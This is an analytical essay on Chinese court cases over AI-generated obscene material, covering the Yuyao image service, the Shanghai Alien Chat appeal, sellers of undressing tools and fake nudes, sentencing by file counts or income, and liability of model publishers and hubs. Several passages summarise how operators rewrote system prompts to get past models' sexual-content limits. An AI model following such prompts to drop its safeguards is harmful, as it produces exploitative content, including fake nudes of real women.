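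The team started with a base model that had built-in limits on sexual content. They rewrote its system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything), set up characters that steered the conversation, and added image generation. 法治日报 puts "trained" in quotation marks and doesn't describe any change to the model's weights, so the case may not have involved fine-tuning or an adapter.

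The six defendants argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court accepted this, but found that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built. It held that the defendants produced the obscene content because they had substantive control over the model's output and their conduct directly caused the content.

Judge Zhu Zhanglin, who handled the case, explained how this fits an offence written with human authors in mind. Zhu said a person produces obscene material by conceiving, designing or arranging it in a way that expresses an idea or feeling. By Zhu's reasoning, Zheng's team did not conceive each picture but did arrange for such pictures to appear, because they kept changing the instructions until they got past the model's limits.

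The "framework" part of the test is very broad, because every hosted image service confines its users to a framework that the operator built, even if the service has a good filter that somebody manages to trick. Zheng's team differs from such operators because it deliberately removed the model's restrictions and charged for the results. Without that element, the test could make any company criminally liable when its filter fails.

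It is also unclear how the test applies to an operator who puts a model online and sells its explicit pictures without having removed any limits. Some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's Janus Pro, readily draw explicit scenes without alteration. A court could still find that the operator had control because they chose the model and designed the service, but prosecutors might prefer to charge them with selling or spreading.

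The Yuyao defendants did not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow it, but they may, because the Supreme People's Court plans to use its database of selected cases to make AI rulings more consistent, according to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

### The Shanghai chat case

The appeal ruling of 3 December 2026 came in a separate case about text from Alien Chat, an app that offered young people an AI companion for intimacy and emotional support. 紫牛新闻's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) sets out the trial court's findings. The two defendants and others connected the app to a foreign language model, rewrote the system prompts to get past its moral limits, and launched it in June 2023. They promoted it with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the users who created them. By the time police stepped in, Alien Chat had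 more than 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of them paying, and had collected more than 3.63 million yuan (about $510,000) in membership fees.

Examiners read 12,495 chats by 150 randomly chosen paying users and judged 3,618 (29%) to be obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 (94%) had at least one obscene chat. The prosecution could fairly cite the share of users, and the defence could fairly cite the share of chats.

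Police, prosecutors and judges could not agree on what the operators had done. 刘 traces the charges against one of the two, whom the newspaper calls Wang:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and spreading obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
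| Police hand over the case | Producing obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Spreading obscene material for profit |
| Trial court convicts, September 2025 | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court convicts, December 2026 | Producing and spreading obscene material for profit |

The trial court rejected the view that the operators had only spread the material, mainly because the rewritten prompts had let the model keep generating obscene content. The appeal court kept "producing" in the offence, so it evidently did not accept that the users or the model were the only producers.

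The court has not yet published its reasons for adding "spreading". 刘 learned the outcome from the defendants' relatives, and 紫牛新闻 learned it from a defence lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, who called the change a slight adjustment. The court may have thought that delivering text to thousands of paying customers counts as spreading it, even though each chat reached only the person who had asked for it. The change did not affect the prison terms of four years and one and a half years. Article 363 sets the same penalties for producing and spreading.

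The defence had more success persuading the appeal court that the technology needed explaining. The court adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 to consider whether recognised experts should explain it, and held a second hearing in May. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) says the court adjourned pending expert opinions, while MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) reports that it was still deciding whether to appoint any experts. Neither 刘 nor 紫牛新闻 mentions expert testimony in reporting the final ruling.

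An expert could have tested whether the defendants' instructions caused the obscene output by giving the model the same requests with and without them. Suppose the model answered 10% of sexual requests with obscene text without the instructions and 80% with them. The instructions would then explain most of the obscene output. If the figures were 75% and 80%, the defendants would have contributed little, and it would be much harder to call them the producers because of their instructions alone. The same comparison would be useful in any case about an altered image model.

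In *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, Cao (2026) interviewed legal experts after the trial. They emphasized developers' duties and warned developers not to cross legal and ethical lines in pursuit of more users. A more basic objection follows from 吴's proposal to define obscenity by sexual autonomy. Most private chats between an adult and a machine coerce nobody and never reach the public, so under that definition many of the 3,618 chats might not be obscene, and the question of who produced them would not arise. Chinese courts have not adopted this definition.

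### The "neutral technology" defence

Defendants in such cases often argue that technology is neutral. They say an image model has many lawful uses, so its maker or operator should not be held responsible for what other people do with it. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since nobody prosecutes a camera manufacturer for the films its customers make.

Zhu accepts that a generative model normally comes with filters against illegal content and is not in itself a criminal tool, but replies that the defendants chose to turn a general-purpose tool into one specialised in obscene material. *北京青年报's “越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？ (2026)*, a commentary on the verdict, makes the same distinction between neutral technology and the people who remove its limits.

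This is a good answer to Zheng's team, but it wouldn't work against a developer who publishes a general model and does nothing more with it. It also depends on telling a specialised tool from a general one, which is easy for a service that advertises sexual chat but much harder for a model that draws everything well, including nudes.

The Supreme People's Court has taken a similar approach in civil cases. Li Jian, one of its senior judges, said that people cannot escape copyright liability by arguing that an AI generated the content, and that liability should match a party's capacity to control the output and its duty of care. *中国青年报's 最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件 (2026)* lists the factors he gave, including the business model, each party's part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and how much they earned. He was speaking only about copyright,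 but a criminal court could reasonably consider the same factors when looking for "substantive control".

Another official, Zhou Jiahai, explained that providers cannot foresee every request and generate too many results to check each one, so they are usually liable only if they fail to act after a complaint. In *新京报's 小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性 (2026)*, the commentator Cheng Zijiao welcomes this as a middle way between excusing platforms as mere toolmakers and blaming them for everything. That reasoning does not apply to the Yuyao and Shanghai operators, who foresaw the obscene output and worked to produce it.

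### Selling a tool and selling pictures

A person who sells undressing software no longer controls it once the customer has it. Haidian District Court in Beijing dealt with such a seller, Zhang, on 19 May 2026. According to 央视新闻's *普通生活照被生成不雅照，起底“AI脱衣”黑色产业链* (2026), a foreign company had released an open image model that could edit uploaded photographs. Zhang trained it further to produce undressing modules, then packaged them with software and instructions so that buyers needed no technical skill.

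He sold the package through groups on a foreign social platform, one of which had 27,000 members, from August 2023 until police caught him in June 2025. The price rose from about 60 yuan to 168 yuan, and he made over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). He reportedly had several thousand paying members, which is hard to reconcile with that income, because even at 60 yuan each, fewer than 1,700 buyers would bring in 100,000 yuan. Investigators may have proved only some of the sales, or the figure may be his profit after costs.

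The court convicted Zhang of illegal use of information networks, sentenced him to 18 months in prison and fined him 20,000 yuan. This offence, in Article 287-1 of the Criminal Law, carries up to three years in prison and covers people who set up online groups for illegal activity or post information about making or selling obscene material. The court could therefore convict him without deciding who had produced his customers' pictures.

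Zhang would probably not have counted as a producer under the control test. He made it possible to create fake nudes, much as Zheng's team created a service for obscene pictures, but his customers ran the software themselves and chose whose photograph to use. He could not see, refuse or stop any of the pictures.

Sellers of finished pictures are the easiest to classify because they operate the model and choose what to deliver. Bai, a technician at a Beijing internet company, turned photographs of women into fake nudes for 1.5 yuan each and sold nearly 7,000 of them to 351 people. In 2024, a court sentenced him to three years for producing and selling obscene material for profit. Some customers wanted pictures of students, teachers or female colleagues. Guo Shuzheng, a prosecutor, told CCTV News that Bai knew buyers might use the pictures for blackmail or spread them.

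Bai's conviction also bears on the doubt about whether a fake nude is obscene if it shows no sexual act. The broadcaster describes his products simply as naked pictures. If that is accurate, at least one court has accepted that a fake nude of a real woman can be obscene, so a prosecution over such images is more likely to succeed than the legal wording alone suggests.

In Jinhua, seven people sold over 130,000 obscene images of characters from Chinese comics, according to *中国新闻周刊's 确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑 (2026)*. One of them, Chen, had worked as a waiter and had no drawing skills. He let fans vote on which character to alter, then generated pictures and sold each set for 5 to 20 yuan. A buyer who had expected ordinary comics paid 10 yuan for a set and reported him to the police in January 2026. On 26 October the court sentenced the seven to between eight months and two years. It suspended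 all the sentences because they had no criminal records, had returned the money and had admitted the offence. In April, police in the same city had announced that they had detained eight people over similar images, and some of the seven may have been among them.

| Defendants | Role | Offence | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuyao, six people | Service operators | Producing obscene material for profit | 3 years 1 month to 3 years 10 months |
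| Shanghai, two people | Service operators | Producing and spreading obscene material for profit | 4 years; 1 year 6 months |
| Zhang, Beijing | Tool seller | Illegal use of information networks | 1 year 6 months |
| Bai, Beijing | Image seller | Producing and selling obscene material for profit | 3 years |
| Jinhua, seven people | Image sellers | Producing, copying, selling and spreading obscene material for profit | 8 months to 2 years, suspended |

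Zhang received half of Bai's sentence, though his conduct may have led to far more abuse. If just 1,000 of his customers had made ten pictures each, they would have produced 10,000 fake nudes, more than Bai sold. The control test is fair in that it holds people responsible for what they can prevent, but it can be lenient towards someone who equips thousands of others. The offence that applies to such a person instead has a low maximum sentence.

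### How many pictures count towards a sentence

The Yuyao service generated over 370,000 still images, far too many for examiners to look at individually. Extending the result of their random sample, in which more than 9,000 of 12,500 were obscene, to the whole collection gives:

9,000 ÷ 12,500 = 72%

370,000 × 0.72 = 266,400 obscene images

With a random sample this large, chance would move the estimate by only about 3,000 in either direction. The rounding in the press reports matters more, because "more than 9,000" could mean anything up to 9,999, which would raise the total to about 296,000. The examiners also checked all 6,000 or so animated images and found over 5,000 of them obscene.

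The estimate is more than 50 times the 5,000 images that can bring a sentence of ten years to life under the 2004 interpretation. The court still treated the offence as "serious" rather than "especially serious", and chose terms near the bottom of the three-to-ten-year range for serious offences.

Zhu argued that because AI can easily generate pictures in bulk, courts should make a reasonable allowance for quantities that the technology has inflated. They should also consider how widely the material spread and how much harm it did, and distinguish bulk production from pictures made on request, and public distribution from private exchanges. Someone who generates huge quantities of material and spreads it widely should still receive a heavy sentence.

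Suppose 250 customers each want one obscene picture and generate 20 versions before they are satisfied. The service has produced 5,000 images, enough to put its operator in the ten-year sentencing band, whereas a human artist would have drawn something much closer to 250. If only the 250 pictures that customers wanted to keep were counted, the operator would face at most three years.

Prosecutors in Jinhua avoided the problem by adding up the defendants' income from sales. They searched the defendants' payment records for the usual prices of picture sets, asked each defendant to identify the sales, and excluded transfers from friends. The court based both the convictions and the sentences on these totals.

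The next table shows how the 2004 thresholds apply to the four obscenity cases, depending on whether a court counts files or income. The Jinhua figures are the totals divided equally among the seven defendants, though their actual shares surely differed.

| Case | Files | Sentence by files | Income (yuan) | Sentence by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuyao | Over 9,000 obscene stills in the sample | 10 years to life | 170,000 | 3 to 10 years |
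| Shanghai | 3,618 obscene chats in the sample | 3 to 10 years | 3.63 million | 10 years to life |
| Bai | Nearly 7,000 | 10 years to life | Just under 10,000 | Below the threshold |
| Jinhua, per person | About 18,600 | 10 years to life | About 23,000 | Up to 3 years |

No defendant received close to ten years. In Yuyao and Jinhua, the sentences fit the income better than the number of files. In Shanghai the reverse was true, at least for the defendant who received four years. This may be because membership fees also paid for chats that were not obscene, but even 29% of 3.63 million yuan is over a million, four times the threshold for the highest band. The courts seem willing to use whichever measure gives a sentence they consider proportionate, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

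Income is also an imperfect measure, because AI makes pictures cheap as well as plentiful. Bai sold thousands of fake nudes but earned less than 10,000 yuan, so he would not have reached the criminal threshold on income alone. Discounting inflated quantities also makes less sense when the pictures show real people, since fake nudes of 20 colleagues wrong each of them, while 20 discarded versions of a cartoon harm nobody in particular. A court could instead count the people depicted, though the 2004 interpretation does not require this.

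### Publishers, hubs and unpaid adapter makers

China appears to have no reported prosecution of a company for publishing base weights, a model hub for hosting them, or anyone for sharing an adapter for free. Unreported cases may exist, because China does not publish every judgment. The foreign company whose model Zhang altered was not a defendant in his case, but that is weak evidence of how a court would treat a Chinese company.

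An ordinary publisher of base weights is unlikely to count as a producer under the Yuyao reasoning, because it loses control of the weights on release, doesn't build the service and doesn't remove its own safeguards. A company that deliberately trained a model on pornography and promoted it for making pornography would have a much weaker defence.

The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 guidelines also offer open-source developers some protection in civil cases. *人民法院报's 以人为本智能向善 (2026)* explains that a court may find developers not liable if they provide code modules free of charge as open source and publicly explain the functions and safety risks. Here the control test favors the developer because, as Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in *央视新闻's 新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！ (2026)*, the developer gives the work away and cannot control what others later build on it.

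This rule may do little to protect the publisher of an image model. It refers to code, and model weights are numbers learned by a computer rather than code written by a person. The Supreme People's Court also placed it among the provisions on intellectual property, so a woman suing over a fake nude could argue that it doesn't apply to her claim. Protection also depends on explaining the risks, and a court might find that the published reports on Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0 fall short because they give no test results for explicit pictures. Developers who want the protection therefore have a good reason to publish such results.

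None of this is a defence to a criminal charge, although Zhou Jiahai said courts should treat innovative work in research and application with care.

A hub has more control than a publisher because it can remove a file or decline to list it. But if it only offers downloads, it does not control what people generate with the files. If it runs adapters on its own servers, it resembles the operators in Yuyao, except that somebody else altered the model. A hub that ranks explicit adapters by popularity or pays their makers has reason to worry about the Shanghai case, because the trial court noted that Alien Chat's operators had used rankings and rewards to attract users. Prosecutors can also use Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law, which does not depend on who produced the material. It covers network service providers that ignore a regulator's order to correct their failings, if illegal information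 then spreads widely.

Someone who shares an adapter for free would normally fall outside Article 363. The non-profit offence in Article 364 is also a poor fit, because an adapter is a file of numbers and depicts nothing. The example pictures its maker posts with it are a more obvious basis for a charge, but the threshold is 400 images.

The offence in Zhang's case fits adapter makers better, because it does not require a profit. An adapter maker who ran a large group and posted instructions for making obscene pictures could fall within it if the court considered the circumstances serious. Zhang's groups, his income and the software he packaged for beginners made the case against him stronger than one against a hobbyist who uploads a single file. It is unclear whether a court would convict that hobbyist. The control test does little to settle the question, because the hobbyist does not control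 the pictures other people make.
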